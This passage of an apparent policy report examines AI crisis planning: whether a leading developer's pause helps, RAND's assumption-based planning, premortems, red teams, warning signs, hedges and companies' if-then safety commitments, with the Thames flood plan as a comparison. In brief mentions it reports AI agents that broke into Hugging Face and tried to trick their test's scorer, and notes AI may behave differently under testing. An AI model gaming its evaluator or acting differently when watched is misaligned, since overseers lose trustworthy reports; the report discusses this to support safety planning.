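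If the company has a one-month lead, a rival overtakes it about four weeks into the pause. The remaining two months of safety work could still be useful, particularly if the company publishes it and the rival adopts it. But the rival's system may have different problems, and the rival has no obligation to wait for the results. If nobody has a clear lead, the pause does not delay more capable AI. It only removes one careful developer from the front, assuming the company is more careful than those that don't pause.

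The result depends heavily on *s*. If AI doubles the pace of rivals' research, they close a six-month lead in three months, and the company finishes the pause level with them. But followers also learn from the leader by copying its methods and training on its models' answers. If they make only half their usual progress once there is nothing new to copy, the company keeps a lead of four and a half months. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to rely on it.

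A joint pause does not require one company to be ahead of the others. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped for three months, their lead over everyone else would matter instead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 generally lags them by just over four months, so Moonshot would be a little more than a month behind when they restarted. If they stopped for six months, Moonshot would pass them. Open models would take longer to match their hacking ability, though probably not much more than six months in total.

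A joint pause has its own difficulties, because each company has to believe that the others have really stopped. The pauses of 2026 offer little guidance because OpenAI's two were so short, lasting 11 days and two weeks. The index usually moves about half a point in two weeks.

### Why planners should still name likely leaders

Planners can still name specific companies. A government that wants to protect AI models from theft has to secure particular buildings, and one that wants to stop a dangerous training run has to know whom to call. It makes little sense to prepare equally for a breakthrough at each of a hundred companies when only three have held first place since 2023, and one of them has held it most of that time.

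Naming a company, like nearcasting, also forces planners to answer concrete questions, such as whether Anthropic would pause with a three-week lead over OpenAI. They can then swap the names and see which parts of the plan still work. A legal power to inspect any frontier developer works just as well if the leader changes, but security clearances for one company's staff or a private understanding with its chief executive are then of little use.

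Planners who name a likely leader may prepare for only that one. If officials impose costly rules on OpenAI alone, its customers and researchers have a reason to move to its rivals, and the most advanced work may move with them. This displacement would resemble the movement of lending from banks to conduits. Rules for all three companies would cost more to enforce but would leave fewer companies outside the rules for customers and researchers to move to.

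The largest recent attempt to cover a group of companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories alongside President Trump. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary, is one page long, and doesn't require anyone to pause.

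All three companies that have held first place on Epoch's index signed the accord, so it does not depend on guessing which of them will lead next. It also covers developers further back, including Meta, which has never held first place. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The heads of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon probably matters more because they rent data centres to other AI companies than because they develop models themselves. If the signatories ever agreed to stop training, Microsoft and Amazon could help confirm that the chips in those data centres were idle.

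No Chinese company signed either. By the end of July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than any model from Meta or xAI, so the accord covers some developers that were behind Moonshot but not Moonshot itself.

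## Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

Few AI plans explicitly list a slow takeoff or a particular company's lead among their assumptions, even when they depend on one. Readers have to work this out, often after something has gone wrong. Assumption-based planning, the method RAND developed for the US Army, helps planners find such assumptions while they can still change the plan.

### A method that starts from the plan

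Dewar and his RAND colleague Morlie Levin began work on the method in 1987, while helping with Army 21, an exercise in which the Army tried to work out how it would fight up to 30 years later. The Army's planners had been extending current trends into a most likely future and planning for that. Dewar and colleagues considered this sound if the most likely future has, say, at least a 50 per cent chance of coming about. In very uncertain times, even the likeliest future may have only a small chance, so a detailed plan for it will probably be wrong. The Berlin Wall fell two years after the work began, and the Army then faced the same problem in planning for the next few years.

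RAND's alternative was to start from something planners can know, which is what their own plan takes for granted. The method has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions and pick out the load-bearing ones.
2. Find which of these are also vulnerable within the period planned for.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that an assumption is becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, or to fail if failure would be welcome.
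5. Choose hedging actions, which leave the planners better placed if an assumption fails.

Dewar's 2002 book on the method uses a plan for a dinner date as an example. Someone who books a table on a restaurant's patio will probably think about the weather, but may never notice they are assuming that the guest likes seafood. The only hard part is noticing the assumption, since asking the guest beforehand would settle it.

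The method needs a plan that contains real choices. The RAND team once tried it on a ranked list of the equipment the Army would want if its budget were unlimited. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. It became worth examining only after the Army had cut it to fit a budget. A list of everything an AI company might do for safety would also rest on assumptions that are too general.

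### How to find what a plan leaves out

The RAND team examined the Army's concept for future operations by reading the documents and interviewing its developers. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 of them stated in the documents. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23, and of those nine they consider only the unstated ones arguably load-bearing. Someone who checked only the stated assumptions might therefore have missed the most important ones.

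A plan's choices are good clues to its unstated assumptions. If an army decides to stress offensive operations, it has turned down an alternative, and a reader can ask what would have to be true for that to be the right choice. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers reveals little, because no army would choose the opposite. Gaps are also clues. If a plan relies on a weapon and never discusses what to do if it fails, the planners have assumed that it will work. Marshall, writing in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, points out that every decision a commander expects to make rests on the assumption that the conditions for making it will be met, including having the necessary information.

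Planners leave some assumptions out because nobody wants to raise them. The Army's concept, for example, assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. The RAND team thought it useful to review even these assumptions occasionally, in private if necessary.

Planning can also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper rival by rebuilding its factory in an unusual way. The company now depends on the new equipment arriving on time, and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which was a worry before the plan. Outsiders can often spot such assumptions more easily than the planners can. Dewar suggests showing them a list captioned "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages them to add obvious ones that are missing. When interviewing the planners themselves, Dewar and colleagues recommend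 asking for general impressions of the plan first, so that people with complaints can air them at the start.

To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. After seeing everyone's questions, each expert wrote a new list, ranked the questions on it and explained how the answers would affect the Army. Fourteen of the 16 completed the exercise. In the scenario they knew nothing about the intervening years, so they could not just extend current trends, and their questions showed which changes they thought would matter.

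One question was whether a rival superpower could destroy the United States. The examples were Russia, a rearmed Japan and an emergent Brazil, but not China, which American planners now treat as their main military competitor. The question was still useful because the team matched it to the unstated assumption that the United States would have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility. That assumption was vulnerable whichever country caught up.

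Planners can also recognise that an assumption is vulnerable without knowing how it will fail. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this could have changed, including an invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, and the disappearance of the threat. The threat did disappear, but Dewar and colleagues think planners would not have picked that as the most plausible possibility.

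### Taking apart a short AI plan

A plan might read, "On detection of a dangerous capability, the leading developer pauses, informs government and admits outside evaluators." It doesn't specify who detects the capability, or when. "Pauses" implies that waiting is better than continuing with more safeguards, which is true only if nobody else overtakes the developer in the meantime. "Informs government" implies that somebody there can act on the news.

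The table below gives rough judgements, scored from 1 to 5, of how much of the plan depends on each of eight assumptions and how easily each could fail by the end of 2028. The last column multiplies the two scores, because the RAND team defined risk as roughly importance times the probability of failure.

| Assumption | Does the plan state it? | How much depends on it | How easily it could fail | Risk |
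|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the capability before it does harm and tell someone who can order a pause | No | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| No rival reaches the same capability during the pause | No | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The developer will pause even if it is costly | Yes | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Government can act on the news before the pause ends | No | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The leading developer is the first to have the capability | In part | 5 | 2 | 10 |
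| Outside evaluators can tell whether it is safe to resume | No | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A pause contains the model that already exists | No | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The danger comes from a capability that a test can reveal | In part | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Detection comes first because the rest of the plan can't start without it and it has already failed once. Before the Hugging Face breach, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the early signs, but the company's leaders did not know how significant they were. The assumption about rivals is nearly as vulnerable, since other developers have typically matched OpenAI's leading models within about three and a half months. The developer's willingness to pause scores 3 for vulnerability because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but it and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026.

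Governments may also be unprepared. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that the UK's risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over time, rather than an acute one. An official who hears from an AI company on a Friday night may have no emergency plan to follow.

The last assumption's vulnerability score depends heavily on the period the plan covers. If people lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a test result may never trigger the plan. This loss is unlikely to have gone far by the end of 2028, so the assumption scores 1. Over 20 years it might score 4, which would tie it with detection for first place.

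Other people could reasonably score the table differently. Someone who thinks a rival is almost certain to catch up during the pause would raise that 4 to a 5, which also produces a tie for first place. According to Dewar, the final ranking often reflects an organisation's values as much as its estimates. But the plan doesn't mention either of the top two assumptions, and only a large change in the scores would move them out of the top half.

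Multiplying scores also treats each assumption separately. Eight assumptions can fail in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider one failure at a time unless a combination clearly deserves attention. In this plan, the assumptions about rivals and about willingness to pause clearly deserve to be considered together. They will tend to fail together because a company with a rival three weeks behind it has more reason to keep going.

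### Premortems

A premortem is a quicker way to look for weaknesses. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it as an exercise for a team about to start a project. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone separately writes down reasons why, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have covered them all, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. With the AI plan, someone might write "nobody told the chief executive", which would point the team to the assumption about detection.

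Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment Klein cited gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but the experiment did not assess how good those reasons were.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each of five groups received different instructions. By Collins's account, the premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

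These results measure the students' confidence, not the quality of the plan. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident, and nobody carried out the plan to find out whether they were. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the students may have fixed real problems or just felt better after writing something down. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students assessing a response to a computer security breach. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between working alone and in groups, though it could easily have missed a small one.

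An experiment by Gallop and colleagues, published in 2016, is more useful because its scenario came from a real project that had missed some serious risks, so the teams' findings could be compared with them. Collins describes how 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at finding the risks the real project had missed.

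A little evidence suggests that premortems also affect performance. Teams of US Army cadets committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they planned with a premortem than when they used the standard military method. EFCOG's *Premortem Best Practices* reviewed 39 premortems over almost eight years at Savannah River, an American nuclear site. It strongly favoured the technique, but the people who wrote it already used premortems.

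People who find a weakness in a plan may still not fix it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams designing computer games. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many teams worried that their game was too complex, but few simplified it. British officials likewise left most of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus unfinished.

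### Red teams and the Millennium Challenge

People in a premortem imagine their plan failing, while a *red team* plays the opponent and tries to make it fail. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes red teams for company boards that are deciding on AI projects. It argues that ordinary risk registers usually list risks within an accepted strategy, whereas a red team should ask which assumptions must be true for the strategy to deserve approval. The proposal is a design that, according to the report, still needs testing against premortems and audits.

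The best-known example of a red team succeeding, and of its organisers struggling with the result, is Millennium Challenge 2002. This US military exercise tested "rapid decisive operations", the concept of using superior information to defeat an enemy quickly. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it took more than two years to prepare and involved over 13,500 people at 25 locations, with some forces real and others simulated. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. OODA Loop recounts that he struck first, early in the game, and sank a fleet of 16 American ships in the simulation.

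The organisers refloated the fleet and restarted the game. Van Riper said they then ordered him not to shoot down approaching aircraft, banned some of his weapons and made him reveal where his units were. The command disputed little of this overall account. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command acknowledged in its own review that it had restricted the enemy side so much that the Americans were sure to win.

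The restart was defensible because thousands of people were in place, and most would have had little to do if the game had ended with the loss of the fleet. The first attack had already shown that the Americans were vulnerable to an enemy who did not wait for them to begin. But once the organisers restricted Van Riper's side, an American victory was no longer evidence that the concept worked.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a declassified memo from the side playing the enemy, quotes the official definition of success, which included revising the concept as well as validating it. By that definition, the exercise could have succeeded without any restrictions. But on 18 July the head of the command had told reporters that the exercise was "the key to military transformation", which must have made a damaging result harder to accept. Organisers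 can reduce this pressure by agreeing beforehand which results would make them change the plan.

### What AI exercises take as given

Designers of any exercise have to fix some things in advance, and participants can't test those things. Exercise Alice, for example, covered a coronavirus outbreak of limited size, so participants didn't have to deal with a pandemic.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI, teams act as governments and AI companies competing to develop more powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games and reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that their agreements were hard to keep. Because the designers chose the competitors and the kinds of technology they could develop, a race in the game is weak evidence that a real one will happen. Players'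 behaviour once they are in a race is better evidence, but it comes from the facilitators' own observations, without a comparison group.

RAND has used a "Day After" game for AI crises. A Horse of Peas, a blog, describes how participants first respond to an unfolding crisis and then see what happens the day after it hits, including whether their measures worked. Finally, they return to the present and discuss what to do now. The game is a good test of whether a government can act on bad news from an AI company. But participants know from the start that there is a crisis, so the game doesn't test the assumption about detection, which scored highest in the table. Testing it would require an exercise that starts weeks earlier, with an ambiguous log entry that a junior engineer may or may not report.

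Designers can also vary an assumption on purpose. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tests a university's written rules against three levels of AI independence. At the first level, a person stays in control of the work; at the second, the AI does a limited task and a person checks the result; at the third, the AI has standing authority to act with little review. The test records the first level at which the rules stop working, for instance because they no longer make clear who is responsible. Testing the AI plan against the same three levels would be useful, because "informs government" means something different if AI agents run most of a company's experiments and people see only summaries.

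### How good the evidence for the method is

Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Following one plan for years would not prove it either, unless someone followed a competing plan alongside it. They propose instead to judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and they call it a success. This is a weak test, since many planners had also found extending current trends useful.

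In his 2002 book, Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises the method has prevented, so he offers examples. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. The example shows that competent planners can overlook an obvious assumption, although finding it helped the company little.

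Dewar also says that the method typically finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. By then all four of the main US armed services had used it, as had at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. RAND still recommends it, including to non-military agencies. So the method probably finds things planners have missed, but a premortem or a sceptical colleague might find them too. Researchers could check this with a test modelled on the torpedo experiment. They could give teams an old plan whose failure they don't know about, have some use RAND's method and others a premortem or an ordinary review, and count how many of the failed assumptions each team finds.

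In AI policy, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, like RAND, objects to planning around a single most likely future, but it starts from many scenarios instead of an existing plan. It works out what a government would need to be able to do in those scenarios, and calls a capability load-bearing if it helps and has no substitute. It tentatively finds that the same capabilities may matter whichever strategy a government prefers. If so, a government could start building them before its officials agree on how likely each danger is.

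This suits a government that has no AI emergency plan to examine with RAND's method. AI companies have already published their safety frameworks, so an outsider could begin the first step now by reading one and marking every unexplained choice.

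## Warning signs and hedges

The AI plan's two weakest assumptions are that staff will notice a dangerous capability in time and tell someone who can order a pause, and that no rival will reach the same capability during the pause. Under RAND's method, each assumption needs a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. Dewar's 2002 book explains the difference with the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour beforehand about borrowing theirs is hedging, because it helps only if the unreliable car breaks down.

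For the AI plan, the actions might be:

| | Staff notice the capability in time | No rival catches up during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | A search of old logs turns up a serious incident that nobody reported | A rival's model passes a private test of the same capability |
| Shaping action | Monitor every training run and test, and send serious alerts straight to the person who can order a pause | Agree with the nearest rivals beforehand to pause together |
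| Hedging action | Install and rehearse a way to cut the data centre off from the internet within minutes, whoever raises the alarm | Give makers of widely used software early access to the model, so that they can fix flaws before a rival's model finds them |

The cut-off limits the damage if the first warning comes from a victim, although it doesn't make staff more alert. Fixing software flaws leaves a rival's model with less to attack but doesn't slow the rival down. The warning sign for detection has already appeared, since Anthropic found three incidents when it reviewed its old test runs.

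### What makes a sign usable

Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they think ambiguity is usually the harder problem. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations stepped in to stop a conflict instead, that would be evidence against the assumption, but even seven such interventions in a row would not prove it wrong. Planners have to judge how much evidence is enough. The AI plan has the same difficulty if a rival's model passes the test once in twenty attempts, so the developer should decide in advance how many passes are enough.

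A warning sign is also unreliable if someone can fake it. The United Nations has no reason to pretend to keep the peace, but a rival may hide its best model or train one for a public test. A model may also try to distort its own results, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they tried to trick their test's scorer. A private test run by an outside body such as AISI is harder to fake, though it can't cover models that a rival keeps to itself.

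A warning sign also has to reach someone who can act on it. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide who should watch for each sign, because it may be someone outside their organisation. Army planners, for example, would leave the monitoring of foreign technology to the intelligence services. Detection failed at this step at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

Finally, the sign has to come early enough. There is often good warning of new weapons, because armies usually demonstrate a technology well before equipping troops with it, and the usual interval is fairly well known. Open-weight AI models have followed a similar schedule in hacking, and AISI estimates that they reach the level of closed models 4 to 7 months later. But in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, anti-tank weapons came as a surprise during the fighting. The assumption that staff will detect a dangerous capability can fail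 in the same way, because the clearest sign that they have missed one is the harm it does. A developer that waits for that sign before preparing the cut-off won't have it ready for the first incident.

Shell's planning for the Troll gas field shows how signposts and hedges can work well together. Dewar and colleagues take the example from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the field, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worried that a reforming Soviet government might end this limit, so they listed people who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

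Shell acted without waiting for the sign. It was already trying to cut the cost of the platform, and it avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. It also began designing an oil trading system, which usually takes years, and had it running when the oil price collapsed. This is a success story, and books rarely cover companies that watched for signs that never came. But Shell's hedges were sensible even without hindsight, since a cheaper platform is worth having at any gas price.

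### How much time a sign leaves

Dewar and colleagues suggest asking first whether there will be any warning. If there will be, a planner can delay a hedging action only if the warning will come early enough to complete it. If there will be no warning, the planner can wait only if the action would still help after the assumption has failed. In either case, the decision depends on how long it takes to read the sign and build the hedge.

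If the quantity of concern doubles every *T* months, planners read the sign *d* months late and the hedge takes *b* months to build, then before the hedge is ready the quantity grows by a factor of

2^((*d* + *b*) / *T*)

If planners read the sign three months late and need twelve months to build the hedge, it grows about 13-fold when it doubles every four months. The table compares this with shorter delays and slower doubling:

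| Delay in reading the sign | Time to build the hedge | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 13.5-fold | 4.4-fold |
| None | 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |

Perfect monitoring helps much less than a hedge that can be built quickly. South Korea's faster approval of new tests after MERS is an example of such a hedge.

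Planners can use the same calculation to decide where to put the signpost. If a hedge needs 15 months and the quantity doubles every four months, the signpost should be at about a thirteenth of the dangerous level. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working month (about 170 hours). The signpost should then be at about 13 hours, or about 38 hours if doubling takes seven months. According to METR's November results, GPT-6 Astra can already complete tasks of about a working week, so the time to start building would have passed in both cases. At the faster rate, the developer would have about eight months left to build a hedge that takes twelve months.

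Task length is a poor measure of danger, and the trend may not continue. But someone who wants to wait for a warning sign has to believe that the danger is much further off or that the hedge is much quicker to build.

Hedges that require construction, new laws or trained people should therefore be in place before any warning sign appears. They include secure data centres, legal powers to inspect a developer, and officials who can understand what they find. Repairing flaws in widely used software also belongs in this group, because thousands of organisations have to install the repairs. Stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from customers takes hours, so it can wait for a sign, provided someone already has the authority and knows how.

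### Triggers in AI companies' rules

The signposts AI companies use are mostly *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. In "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" (2024), Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to ensure that customers could not easily get such help from it. If-then commitments allow people who disagree about whether or when a danger will come to agree on what to do if it does. Companies also avoid paying for safeguards that they turn out not to need.

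That last advantage is smaller than it looks, because a company that waits until a model crosses the line may not have time to prepare its response. The company also needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone make a weapon, though it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous sign when a false alarm means only that the model refuses some harmless questions about biology. Companies would probably be less cautious if the commitment were to stop training.

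Tests can also become too easy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests of whether AI could do the company's research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. These employees know the work better than outsiders do, but the sample was small and their employer wanted to release the model.

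A threshold can also be more exact than the measurement used to test it. Anthropic set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, but METR staff who estimated a speed-up of about two would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That range is too wide to show whether the company has reached the threshold. When Anthropic later told investors that AI had met it, the company was relying on a forecast. Acting on a forecast gives more time to prepare, but outsiders cannot check this one without Anthropic's private data.

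Some thresholds are designed to be met only after the change they measure is under way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level for improving AI, one labelled a leading indicator and the other a lagging indicator. The leading indicator was an AI agent better than any human research scientist. The lagging indicator was a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with this pace continuing for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator was met.

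Companies also rewrite their rules when the rules are about to become burdensome. About a week before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic reduced the set of employees its security had to stop from stealing a model. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's commitment therefore depends on the same weak assumption about rivals as the AI plan.

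Such changes can be justified, since people who write rules for future systems will get some of them wrong. But when a company changes a rule just before it takes effect, it is hard to tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a constraint. A company could reassure outsiders by applying stricter rules at once and delaying looser ones until someone independent had reviewed them.

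### A plan that follows the sea

Flood planners have had more success in tying decisions to measurements. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that builds partly on RAND's. Planners first work out when each measure would stop being good enough, for instance when the sea would be too high for a wall. They call this an *adaptation tipping point*. They then draw a diagram, like a metro map, of the measures they could switch to at each point. They start the next step when a signpost reaches a set value, called a *trigger*.

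In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. One replacement would last only about five more years, two would last a century in every scenario, and another would last a century in all but one. A planner might still choose a less durable measure if it is cheap and leaves the others available. The dates need only be roughly right. For example, a planner could estimate that a tipping point will come in about 50 years, at the earliest in 40 and at the latest in 60.

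The best-known plan of this kind protects London and the Thames Estuary from the sea. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan is based on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Every five years the agency reviews signs such as sea level, the condition of the flood walls and the number of people at risk, and every ten years it updates the plan (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*).

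One limit in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) is an average of 50 closures a year for the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against very high tides. The limit exists because each closure leaves less time for maintenance. As the sea rises, the agency can stay below it by raising the walls upstream, so that the gates can remain open on more tides.

The Environment Agency's 2021 review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The agency also chose to use the highest rate of rise in new national climate projections. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the resulting changes. The deadline for raising the upstream walls was brought forward from 2065 to 2050. The deadline for deciding whether to upgrade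 or replace the Thames Barrier was brought forward from 2050 to 2040, to allow enough time for planning and approval before the new defence has to be working in 2070.

The Environment Agency changes the dates by which the walls must reach each height, but not the heights. AI companies, by contrast, have tended to change what a threshold requires as they get closer to it.

The method suits the sea partly because sea level changes slowly. In the 15 months needed to read a sign and build the hedge in the earlier example, the Thames would rise about 4.5 millimetres. Over the five years between reviews it would rise 18 millimetres, whereas a quantity that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold. Anyone can also put a gauge in the water, while AI developers own most of the data relevant to AI. Engineers know how sea level affects the chance of a flood, but nobody knows how to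 convert an AI test score into a probability of disaster. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested, which the sea does not.

Even on the Thames, planners have to decide from projections rather than wait for the water to reach a mark, because up to 30 years can pass between choosing a new barrier and having it ready. Their 2040 deadline for that choice may be too late. According to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, a second-hand account of a Financial Times report, unnamed officials think the current barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it closes more often than expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If the officials are right and a replacement chosen in 2040 takes 30 years, it will be ready 10 to 20 years late.

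AI developers could still borrow part of the method. They could publish a map showing the order of safeguards, how long each takes to build, and which early decisions would rule out later ones. They would need to review the map every few weeks and start work on safeguards that take a long time to build without waiting for a trigger.

### What signs and hedges cost

A sensitive alarm goes off too often. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 AI tasks, of which 10 are dangerous. If the monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 109 alerts, and only 1 in 12 is real. Staff who have checked a hundred false alerts will be less careful with the next. A needless pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts does little harm, because a short pause is easy to reverse, but a trigger that shuts down a company for three months needs much stronger evidence.

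Most hedges also turn out to be unnecessary. If an assumption has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a hedge against its failure will go unused nine times out of ten, and people will criticise it as a waste. Britain's sleeping contracts for vaccines reduced this problem in 2009 because they took effect only when a pandemic came, though the country still ended up with more vaccine than it needed.

A hedge can even undermine the main plan. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. Standing your ground and looking fierce may prevent an attack, but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. A developer that has agreed to pause with its rivals might keep a team ready to resume training within a day, in case one of them cheats. If the rivals find out, they may conclude that the developer intends to cheat and prepare to cheat too. Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping such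 hedges secret or leaving them until the shaping action is clearly failing. For AI developers, secrecy is probably the worse option, because a joint pause depends on letting others check compliance.

Planners can put these costs together by comparing the value of buying a hedge now with the value of waiting for a sign:

buy now = *p* × *B* − (*C* + *D*)

wait = *p* × *w* × *B* − *r* × (*C* + *D*)

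Here *p* is the chance that the assumption fails, *B* is the loss the hedge would then prevent, *C* is its cost and *D* is the damage it does to the main plan. *w* is the chance that, if the assumption fails, the sign leaves enough time to build the hedge. *r* is the overall chance that the sign appears, including false alarms.

Suppose an assumption has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and a hedge costing £10 million would prevent a loss of £200 million if it did. The hedge does no damage to the main plan. Buying it now has an expected net value of £30 million. Waiting for a warning sign before buying it is worth £17 million if the sign has a 30 per cent chance of appearing but would come in time for only half of the failures. Waiting is better only if the sign would come in time for more than about 83 per cent of failures, or 65 per cent if the hedge also does £10 million of damage to the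 main plan.

Planners should buy a hedge now if doing so is worth more than either waiting or doing nothing. If they can't afford all such hedges, they should start with those that gain the most per pound from being bought early. They can often split a hedge, paying now for the part that takes longest and leaving the rest until a warning sign appears.

In the AI plan, the internet cut-off should come first. It is a small burden compared with a serious breach, its warning sign may come too late, and it does little harm to the developer's other goals. Early access for software makers is also urgent, because a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves little time to repair and update everything. But it has a larger *D*, since the model could leak from each additional organisation with access. The developer could begin with the few companies whose software most other systems depend on. The standby team for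 resuming training can wait, because it takes little time to assemble and does the most damage to the pause it is supposed to protect.
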